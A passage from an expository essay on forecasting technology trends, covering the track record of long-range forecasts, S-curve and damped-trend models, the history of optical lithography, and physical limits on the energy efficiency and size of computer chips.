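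Even forecasts that can be checked rarely include a probability. If half of someone's predictions come true, their calibration is excellent if they gave each one a 50% chance, but terrible if they gave each one 90%. Baselines are usually missing too. Nobody polled educated people in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, so it is impossible to tell how many were obvious at the time. Muehlhauser also finds the random-guess comparisons in the Fye and Mullins studies unconvincing. He adds that most forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody had arranged to check their answers.

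Open Philanthropy tried to fill the gap by funding a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. In it, Mullins (2018) aimed to verify at least 400 long-range forecasts and test which methods and subjects had more accurate ones. Mullins treated each forecast as a claim that an event would first happen around a certain year, which suits forecasts of inventions but few others. For example, one forecast was that 52.0% of working-age German women would be registered as employed in 1990. This is a claim about the level in a single year, and the share can pass 52% several times. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from the results.

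The best-designed research on forecasting mostly concerns shorter periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts precise questions with fixed answer options, so that he could compare their forecasts with random guessing. Some forecasts were for 25 years ahead, but nearly all those that had come due when he reported the results in 2005 were for five years or less. His later Good Judgment Project mostly asked about events one to six months away. In that project, superforecasters, the people with the best records, were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. Ordinary forecasters did little better than chance at a year. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes in national borders.

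Muehlhauser's remedy is to run experiments that collect forecasts now and check them later. Researchers would put many precise long-range questions to competing forecasters, assign forecasting methods at random, require probabilities, and record what a simple baseline such as a trend line predicts. They would commit in advance to checking the answers under a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for stating their true beliefs. A common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Under this rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. For questions that can't be worded precisely, the organizers could name judges in advance and ask forecasters to predict the verdict, though this is often expensive.

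The drawback is that the results take at least ten years to arrive. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, according to Alexander, so it has become easy to produce thousands of forecasts, but they take just as long to check. It is still unknown how far that skill carries over to other kinds of question.

### Experts against cost models

A study of energy costs met several of Muehlhauser's conditions. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked two sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019. Both sets gave ranges of probable costs for six technologies, including solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear power. One set was collected from earlier expert forecasts, and the other came from models that used only data from before the forecast date.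 Some of the models extended cost as an exponential in time, which the study calls Moore's law, and others used Wright's law.

The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The experts were also overconfident, since their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much less often than the models' ranges did. But almost every forecast from both groups underestimated how far costs would fall, probably because government support and growing markets changed the energy industry.

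The comparison is somewhat biased toward the models, because the experts answered in real time while Meng and colleagues chose the models afterwards, when hindcasts had shown that these methods work. It also covers only six technologies and at most ten years. Still, it is direct evidence that a forecaster with decent data on past costs should start from the trend and ask experts to justify any departure from it.

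### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The newest forecasts to come due are about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

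| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon (length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
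| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

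Todd's forecasts in the table were more bullish than most people's. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right.

Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend held. He also misread benchmark scores. When a test is still very hard for AI, progress tends to multiply the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that 10% may next become 20%, not 12%.

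The scoring leans toward finding underestimates because Todd wrote in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. If AI passes a forecast level early, we already know the forecast was too low, but we can't tell that a forecast was too high until its date arrives. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. This bias cannot explain the whole pattern, because AI also beat forecasts for the end of 2025.

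Accuracy over 18 months is very weak evidence of accuracy over 15 years. All these forecasts cover the same short period, so one unexpectedly fast stretch was enough to make nearly all of them too slow. A 15-year forecast spans ten such stretches. If someone extrapolated the pace of the last 18 months over 15 years, their record would be a tenth as long as the horizon, and by the random-walk formula the variance from misjudging the slope would be ten times the variance from future shocks. Spending on AI training also cannot keep growing at its recent rate for 15 years, but it could for 18 months, so nobody in Todd's comparison had to predict when that growth would end.

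## Can a slowdown be seen before it arrives?

Growth in a computing trend often slows before it stops, but the slowdown gives forecasters little early warning if growth follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The early slowing is smaller than ordinary year-to-year variation, and by the time it is unmistakable, the ceiling is close.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

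The usual form of S-curve is the logistic, which grows at a rate of

change in y per year = k(1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the current level, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate the quantity would have without a ceiling. Dividing by y gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − y/L). While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is practically exponential. At half the ceiling the growth rate has halved, and at the ceiling it is zero. Solving the equation gives

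y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀, the inflection point, is the date when y passes half the ceiling. Yearly additions get larger until t₀ and smaller afterwards.

Suppose that a quantity far below its ceiling doubles every two years, so that k is ln 2 / 2, or 0.347.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with full rate | Doubling time | Years until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
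| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.0 years | 20 |
| 1% | 99% | 2.0 years | 13 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.2 years | 6.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 2.7 years | 3.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 years | 0 |

When a quantity on a logistic curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10% below the full rate of 0.347 per year, yet it will reach half the ceiling in about six years (ln 9 / 0.347). Extending the current growth rate for ten years would give a 23-fold increase. The logistic curve gives less than eightfold, and the ceiling limits any increase to tenfold.

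A 10% slowdown is very hard to detect. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24. An average over m years has a standard error of 0.24/√m, so it would take about 92 years of data for a slowdown of 0.05 a year to exceed two standard errors. A sustained halving of the rate would take about four years. Transistor counts may be less noisy than costs, which would shorten both times, but a forecaster watching only the trend should expect to notice a slowdown when the rate has fallen by about half, and not much earlier.

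### Estimating the ceiling from the data

Forecasters often try to predict a slowdown by fitting an S-curve to past data and reading off the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this tends to fail. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling. After the inflection point, new data pin down the ceiling but add little about the early growth rate.

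In an extreme example, the braking term is min(1, 2 − 2y/L) instead of 1 − y/L, so growth is perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, and no amount of perfect data from before that point could distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to that data would still give a definite ceiling, but its precision would come from the assumption that growth is logistic. A real technology could behave like this if its early users are enthusiasts and the rest of the population adopts it for different reasons.

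The errors also tend to put the slowdown too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so these fits kept implying that the final total would be about twice the current one. Predictions of "peak oil" have been similarly early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose.

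Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the size of such errors by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data with known ceilings. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling was within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. At a two-year doubling time, 20% is about six months of growth. But the rule applies only once the quantity has reached half its ceiling, when its percentage growth rate has already halved. It also assumes logistic growth, which the simulated data followed but a real technology may not.

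Theodore Modis estimates that he fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves over 22 years, probably more than anyone else. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he warns that a fitted curve levels off as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he runs several fits and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the expected error.

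A ceiling from engineering or physics could give much earlier warning, even if it is known only roughly. A tenfold error in the ceiling is 3.3 doublings, so at a two-year doubling time it shifts the predicted date of the slowdown by less than seven years. But it is hard to know whether a supposed ceiling is real.

### The long life of optical lithography

Chip makers print circuit patterns using optical lithography. A machine called an aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive resist. The finest line it can print limits how small transistors can be. From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted that the technology was about to reach its limit. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied why they were repeatedly wrong, using development records from 1962 to 1986 and interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry.

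The predictions started from a sound formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the optics, the resist and how well the chip maker controls the process. In the late 1970s, experts believed that wavelengths much below 240 nanometers were impractical, that k₁ was about 1, and that apertures could not exceed about 0.167. These values give 240 / 0.167, or about 1,400 nanometers (1.4 micrometers).

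The limit on the aperture came partly from the depth of focus, which is the distance from the silicon surface within which the image is sharp. It equals 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chip makers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1, the depth of focus divided by the feature size is 0.5 / aperture, which equals 3 when the aperture is 0.167. A larger aperture would print finer lines but leave too little room for error.

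Experts therefore expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to replace light before the end of the 1980s. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Instead, three of the numbers in the calculation changed.

| Assumption | Late 1970s | By the early 1990s | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture | At most 0.167 | Up to 0.50 | New lens designs and materials |
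| Depth of focus needed | 3 times the smallest feature | About equal to the smallest feature | Chip makers' skill in managing focus |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 in production, below 0.5 in research | Better resists, alignment and process control |
| Resulting limit | 1.4 micrometers | About 0.2 micrometers | |

An aperture of 0.50 was enough to lower the limit to 0.48 micrometers, and improvements in k₁ lowered it further.

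Henderson found that experts had mistaken the industry's current performance for a physical limit. The dominant machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors and could not achieve an aperture much above 0.167. Machines using refractive lenses, which bend light as it passes through glass, reached the market in 1978 and could achieve much higher apertures. Experts also regarded optics as a mature science, but Nikon and Canon then entered the business and made a series of advances in lens design. After years of incremental work, people in the industry no longer noticed that lenses, resists and customers' requirements could all change.

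Such predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If chip makers had moved their research money to X-rays on schedule, optical lithography might have stopped improving, and people would have blamed the laws of optics rather than the loss of funding.

When Henderson wrote, the experts put the new limit at about 0.20 micrometers and expected optical lithography to be replaced within three or four years. They were wrong again. According to SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, the case for X-ray lithography rested entirely on the belief that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 micrometers, but chip makers went on to use light for the 14-nanometer process node. The physicist Ronald Goossens puts k₁ below 0.30 for today's most demanding layers. With a k₁ of 0.30 and the 193-nanometer wavelength and 1.35 aperture of the most advanced machines of this kind, the formula gives a smallest feature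 of 43 nanometers, about a thirtieth of the limit from the 1970s.

Experts made the opposite mistake about the eventual successor, expecting it too soon. In 2002 the trade journalist Hank Hogan reported that the industry expected its best machines to use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.4 nanometers, by the end of the decade. In 2014 EEJournal, an electronics magazine, reported that the technology still had not arrived. Progress continued because engineers found ways to extend the old method.

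Lithography is a single example, chosen because it lasted unexpectedly long, so it cannot show that predicted limits are usually wrong. The leakage that Dennard and colleagues noted did end the rapid growth in clock speeds. That limit depended on temperature, which designers of ordinary computers could not lower much, whereas the lithography limit depended on lenses, resists and factory practice, which companies were paying people to improve. A forecaster can ask whether a predicted limit depends on something engineers can change.

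### Successive S-curves

Even if one technology reaches a real ceiling, another may take over. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in 2001 that computing power as a whole keeps growing exponentially because each method follows an S-curve and a new method replaces it as the curve levels off. By his count this had already happened at least four times, as computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

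An article in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, makes a similar case under the name "technology jumping". It reproduces Kurzweil's graph, on which computing speed rises by 14 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000. The article gives a doubling time of 1.3 years, but that rise works out to about 2.2 years. Companies have a strong reason to jump to a new technology, since they lose customers to competitors if they stay with an aging one. The article concludes that exponential growth will probably continue for decades.

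Growth stays on the same exponential, though, only if each new technology arrives in time and has a much higher ceiling. If technologies last 20 years each and computing doubles every two years, each ceiling has to be about a thousand times higher than the last. Four successful jumps are weak evidence that a fifth will follow, especially since people drew the graph after they knew which technologies had succeeded.

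The article counts the move to several processors per chip as a successful jump. The move succeeded for total calculations per second but not for the speed of a single processor, so whether a trend survives a jump depends on what the forecaster measures.

Modis calculates that the handover between two S-curves is smoothest when the new technology is at about 3% of its ceiling as the old one reaches about 90% of its own. This suggests that a gap is likely if an old technology is clearly slowing and nobody is yet using a plausible replacement, even on a small scale.

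### Steps and waits

Real technologies also tend not to follow smooth curves. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracked the best product on sale in each of 25 technologies across six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries. Performance often stayed flat for years and then jumped. The average wait between improvements was almost 20 years for incandescent lamps and 15 months for magnetic storage.

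A model called Step And Wait predicts the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes. Its developers held back the last five years of data and compared its forecasts with those of other models. The table gives the typical error for versions of the models that used only each technology's performance history.

| Model | Typical error over five years |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Factor of 1.22 |
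| No further improvement | Factor of 1.27 |
| Logistic S-curve | Factor of 1.31 |
| Gompertz, another S-curve | Factor of 1.36 |
| Exponential | Factor of 1.57 |

A flat line beat the logistic curve, which beat the exponential. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced the error to a factor of 1.14 for Step And Wait and 1.35 for the exponential, but slightly increased the logistic curve's error, to 1.36.

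These results are poor evidence about the long-run rate of progress. A flat-line forecast would be badly wrong over 20 years for anything that keeps improving, and the Step And Wait model implies steady average growth if its steps and waits keep the same average size. None of the 25 series measures transistor density or processor speed. The results do show how easily a normal pause can be mistaken for the end of a trend. For example, the price-performance of AI chips hardly rose between early 2023 and mid-2024, before Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. A logistic curve fitted in mid-2024 would probably have put the ceiling only slightly above the level at that time.

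### Predicted dates for the end of Moore's law

Several prominent people have nevertheless predicted when progress will end. In April 2005 Gordon Moore said that transistors were approaching the size of atoms and that the industry had another 10 to 20 years before it reached a fundamental limit. He added that the barrier was two or three generations away, which was as far ahead as engineers had ever been able to see. If engineers can never see more than three generations ahead, some barrier will always seem to be about that far away, and a date based on it is weak evidence of when progress will end.

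The 20 years Moore gave the trend ended in 2025, when chip makers were still introducing denser processes. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior vice president at Intel, predicted in May 2008 that the trend would continue through 2029. That forecast has not yet been settled, and Intel had a commercial interest in sounding confident. Kurzweil expected exponential growth to last at least another century.

These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest. Moore was talking about transistor size, which can reach a limit while computing keeps getting cheaper. Kurzweil was talking about computing by any technology, and his forecast allows for the end of silicon chips. Others have tied the end to falling demand or to a physical constant, and arrived at different dates.

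The Uncertain Future was a web application from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, it used probability distributions supplied by its users to calculate the chance of a major disruption, either a global disaster or the invention of human-level AI. One question was when Moore's law, defined as a doubling of computing power per dollar about every 18 months, would level off. Users could enter their own 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile, or load a distribution representing the views of Moore, Gelsinger or Kurzweil.

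A distribution is more useful than a date because a forecaster can carry the uncertainty into later calculations. But the experts had stated only dates or ranges, so the designers had to make up the spread around them. Users also had to assume that nothing very disruptive, such as a nuclear war or human-level AI, would happen first. That condition matters to anyone using the answer to forecast AI, because AI could speed up chip design.

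### Ways to model a gradual end

A forecaster who expects growth to fade at some unknown time can build that into the forecast. Suppose a quantity now doubles every two years and the forecast covers 20 years. If that rate holds, the quantity will double 10 times and grow 1,024-fold.

The simplest adjustment is a constant yearly risk *h* that the trend stops for good, known as a hazard rate. Over T years, the expected time spent growing is

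(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

With a 5% risk each year that growth stops, it lasts an average of 12.6 of the 20 years, or 6.3 doublings. But there is a 37% chance that growth lasts the full 20 years, and a 10% chance that it stops within about two. In the median case it stops after 14 years, when the quantity has grown about 120-fold.

Another option, suited to a technology whose problems get steadily harder, is to let each doubling take longer than the one before. If the first takes 2 years and each later one takes 10% longer, n doublings take 2 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1 years. Over 20 years this gives n = 7.3, or about 7 completed doublings, compared with 10 if every doubling took 2 years. Growth never stops under this model, but after 20 years a doubling takes four years.

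A damped trend reduces the growth rate by a fixed percentage every year. If growth on a log scale in each year is φ times that of the year before, 20 years of damped growth are worth

φ + φ² + … + φ²⁰

years at the original rate. With φ = 0.95 the sum is 12.2 years, or 6.1 doublings. However long the forecast, the sum never exceeds 19 years, so the quantity has a ceiling of about 720 times its present level. The result depends heavily on φ. At 0.90 there are only about 4 doublings in the first 20 years, and the ceiling is 23 times the present level.

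| Model | Doublings in 20 years | Growth in 20 years | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 1,024-fold | 2 years |
| 5% yearly risk of stopping | 6.3 on average | About 120-fold in the median case | 2 years, or growth has stopped |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 7.3 | About 150-fold | About 4 years |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.95 | 6.1 | About 70-fold | About 5.6 years |

The damped trend and the 5% risk produce nearly the same average number of doublings, but they call for different plans. Growth is moderate under the damped trend, whereas the 5% risk leaves a good chance of the full 1,024-fold increase and a good chance of far less, so a company building factories would need to prepare for both.

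Damping has the best track record of the three. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a paper on retail forecasting, reports that forecasts assuming a constant trend run too high at long horizons, while damped trends are robust and hard to beat. Damped trends have also generally beaten undamped ones in the M competitions, which test forecasting methods against the withheld later values of thousands of business and economic series. But the forecasts for yearly series in those competitions extend only about six years, and most of the series have nothing to do with technology. Farmer and Lafond detected no bias in undamped cost forecasts up to 11 years ahead, so damping may be too pessimistic for chips over the next decade. Damping is more reasonable beyond that, where progress in their hindcasts tended to be slower than forecast.

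### Will a trend last as long again?

The hazard model needs a yearly risk, and 5% was only an example. One way to choose the risk is from the trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 that, without other information, an observer should assume that they are seeing something at a random moment in its lifetime. There is then an even chance that it is in the first half of its life, and so an even chance that it will last at least as long again. More generally, for something that has lasted A years,

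chance of lasting at least another F years = A / (A + F)

The Lindy effect is a similar claim about things that don't wear out, such as books and ideas. The longer they have lasted, the longer they are likely to continue to last. In both cases the risk of ending falls with age. Under Gott's rule, something that has lasted A years has a current yearly risk of 1/A.

Moore published his first forecast 61 years ago. The rule therefore gives Moore's law an even chance of lasting until 2087 and a 75% chance of lasting 20 more years. With a constant 5% annual risk of ending, the 20-year chance would be 37%. The rule's estimates depend heavily on the starting date. Kurzweil's broader trend began around 1900, which raises the 20-year figure to 86%.

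Testing the rule on trends that have ended proves very little. Suppose the growth in processor speed that followed Dennard scaling lasted from 1974 to 2004. In 1984, the rule would have put the median end date at 1994, ten years too early. In 1994, it would have put it at 2014, ten years too late. For any trend that has ended, the median forecast is too early throughout the first half and too late throughout the second. Averaged over every year of the trend, the rule is right about half the time only because of how Gott defined it.

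The rule's estimate of the chance that a trend will end soon is also lowest just before the trend ends. In 2003 it would have put the chance that processor speed would stop rising within a year at only about 3%, although engineers by then knew about the leakage. Forecasters also tend to ask how long a trend will last when they see signs of trouble, rather than at random moments, and those signs are more likely to appear late in a trend's life.

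A trend's age also doesn't indicate what it would take for the trend to continue. The rule gives the rapid growth in AI training costs since 2020 a 38% chance of lasting another ten years, though a single training run would then cost tens of trillions of dollars. Moore's law has the same problem. Doubling every two years for 61 years produces a 1.5 billion-fold increase, and lasting another 61 years would require a further 1.5 billion-fold increase. If chip makers achieved this only by shrinking transistors on a flat chip, the distance between neighboring transistors would have to fall from tens of nanometers to about a thousandth of a nanometer, far smaller than an atom.

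## How close are the physical limits of computing?

Early growth data contain almost no information about a trend's ceiling, so forecasters look for one in physics. If the ceiling is R times the current level, and the quantity multiplies by g each year, growth at that rate can last at most

years remaining = ln R / ln g

The result is the latest date by which growth must slow. Growth may well slow earlier, as on an S-curve, and the quantity then reaches its ceiling later or not at all.

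Energy efficiency is a good example because physics limits it more directly than it limits cost. For AI chips it is usually measured in operations per joule (one watt of power for one second). Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that conventional chips can reach about 290 trillion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1.4 trillion, so the limit is 207 times higher. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the limit ln 207 / ln 1.4 = 15.8 years after the H100's release, so the trend must slow by about 2038. The standard deviation of the estimated limit is a factor of five, which moves the date by just under five years either way.

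Newer chips change the answer only slightly. In November 2026 Nvidia reported that systems built on its latest chip, Rubin, had shipped. By Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt data center full of Rubin chips performs 1.6 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, including the power for cooling and networking. The chip alone performs more, but fewer than 4 trillion if it draws more than 1,000 watts, as HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* expects. Starting from these figures puts the latest date between 2039 and 2042. The date is later because 16-bit efficiency has grown by less than 30% a year since the H100, so the trend may already be slowing for 16-bit operations.

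### Landauer's bound

The firmest ceiling comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the bound is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit that may be 0 or 1 forces two possible physical states into one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the bit must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least that much. Ordinary logic circuits discard information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different input pairs, so the input can't be recovered from that output.

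*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that a 2012 experiment confirmed the lower bound on the energy needed to erase a bit. The experimenters stored a bit in the position of a tiny bead held by laser light, and erasing it took close to the minimum energy.

Cooling the chip does not lower the minimum total energy. A chip at temperature T₁ in a room at T₂ has a lower bound of kT₁ ln 2, but a refrigerator must pump that heat out. Even an ideal refrigerator multiplies the total energy by T₂/T₁, which brings the minimum back to kT₂ ln 2. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) considers a chip at 0.015 kelvin, for which the factor is 20,000.

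Modern chips are also very far from Landauer's bound. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* puts the heat from a modern logic gate at typically 100,000 times the minimum. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, it would take 34 years to reach the bound, until about 2060. Practical machines cannot get all the way there, because reaching the bound requires a system to stay in equilibrium throughout. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that any computation that finishes in a finite time must therefore use more energy. Markov cites two other limits, calculated from basic physics, that would allow Moore's law another 150 and 600 years, but he considers them too loose to constrain practical computers.

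### The limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues looked for a tighter ceiling by adding up the energy that a conventional chip would use if engineers optimized it only for efficiency. Most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

They chose a range for each term, then drew thousands of random combinations.

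| Quantity | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's bound with a margin for reliability |
| N, transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, with or without control circuits |
| C, wire capacitance per meter | A tenth of today's value up to today's | Better insulation and wider spacing |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | About five times the distance between gates |
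| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Published minimums and industry projections |

Ho and colleagues' central result is a ceiling of 4,700 trillion operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They divided this by 16 to get the 16-bit figure, because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. At this ceiling, each switch and its wire would still use about 250 times Landauer's bound. At the middle of the ranges, the wires and transistors use about the same amount of energy.

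Voltage strongly affects the ceiling because the formula squares it. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues ruled that out for practical circuits. Some researchers find that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, while others argue that a useful chip needs at least 0.5 volts. If the minimum is 0.5 volts, the ceiling falls by a factor of two to three, and the trend must slow about three years earlier.

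This ceiling applies only to digital circuits that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn the energy of every switching operation into heat. Ho and colleagues assumed such circuits and excluded optical wiring, carbon nanotubes and computing inside memory, although all three are physically possible.

An efficiency ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running one for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity. If the hardware were free, computing would be 11 times cheaper. Adding the full 207-fold gain in efficiency would make it about 2,300 times cheaper than on the H100. After that, the cost could fall only if electricity prices fell, and total AI compute could grow only if its owners bought more power.

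### How small can a transistor get?

Limits on transistor size are less definite, partly because each component has its own. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* lists published minimums from about 0.5 nanometers, the spacing of silicon's crystal lattice, to 3 nanometers for gate length. In a 2020 prototype, the fin that carries the current was less than a nanometer wide. Production chips are much coarser than their process names suggest. In the "3-nanometer" process, gates are about 48 nanometers apart. Several problems appear long before transistors reach atomic size, so there may be less room to shrink them than this gap suggests.

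One limit is leakage. By the 22-nanometer node, the insulating layer under the gate had shrunk to about 0.5 nanometers, only a few atoms thick. Electrons can tunnel through a layer that thin, and a few missing atoms change how the transistor behaves. Leakage rose from 0.01% of switching power at the 1-micrometer node to about 10% at 100 nanometers, and in the early 2000s the industry expected it to dominate by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted FinFETs, whose gates wrap around a raised fin of silicon and control the current much better. A 2014 study estimated leakage at less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

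Contact resistance has become a bigger concern. Current enters and leaves a transistor through metal contacts. A contact's resistance is inversely proportional to its area, so halving its length and width quadruples the resistance. Halving a wire's width and thickness also quadruples its resistance per millimeter, while capacitance per millimeter hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. As a result, signals slow down and designers have to add amplifiers along the wires. Markov reported in 2014 that 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips only relayed signals.

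Heat is the other main obstacle. Since the end of Dennard scaling, packing transistors more tightly has concentrated their heat. An H100 gives off 700 watts from about eight square centimeters of silicon. Markov explains that designers must keep some transistors off or run them slowly to stop a chip from overheating.

Hiramoto and Wakabayashi's 2025 conference paper, *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, shows that the sizes used to name process nodes have shrunk almost exponentially for more than 45 years, but improvements in speed and energy efficiency have slowed, and power density is rising.

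### A 2022 forecast checked against 2026 chips

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast when GPUs would stop improving, based on how small transistors and cores can get. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of processing cores explained 95% of the variation in performance. The model extended both trends until transistors reached a minimum size, between 0.7 and about 3 nanometers. After that, GPUs could improve only if their cores were built from fewer transistors, until the cores could not be made any simpler.

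The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. These figures exclude tensor cores, circuits specialized for the matrix multiplications in AI. The table compares chips on both measures, using data from Epoch AI and Nvidia.

| Chip | Year | 32-bit, without tensor cores (trillions per second) | 16-bit, with tensor cores (trillions per second) |
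|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 |
| Biren BR100 | 2022 | 260 | 1,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 160 | 1,300 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 |

Some chips were already within the predicted final range in 2022 and 2023, but none has come close to the top of it. This is consistent with the forecast, but it is too early to confirm it because the earliest predicted date for the plateau is 2027.

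Designers have meanwhile focused on things other than 32-bit performance. In the model, the 32-bit performance of top GPUs doubles every 2.7 years, but Nvidia's took about four years to double from the H100 to Rubin. Its 16-bit performance quadrupled over the same period. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That is about four times as many as the H100, so 16-bit performance per transistor barely changed. Part of the increase came from putting two large pieces of silicon in one package, which raises performance per chip without making the silicon cheaper.

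The forecast's dates are less reliable than its performance range. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the process node's name as their measure of transistor size. They found that the name had closely tracked the smallest physical dimension, but it could reach 0.7 nanometers while gates were still tens of nanometers apart.

### What could raise the ceilings?

**Lower precision** gives large gains that soon run out. Going from 16 bits to 4 should ideally save a factor of 16, and Rubin can perform almost nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones. But Ho and colleagues already assumed 4-bit numbers when they calculated their ceiling. Going from 4 bits to 1 could save at most another factor of 16, if AI systems could still learn with 1-bit numbers.

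**Specialized designs** mostly bring chips closer to the existing ceiling. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would need, but removing that overhead would make the chip less flexible. Designs that compute inside memory could raise the ceiling, because fetching one bit from main memory takes about as much energy as 30 operations on 16-bit numbers.

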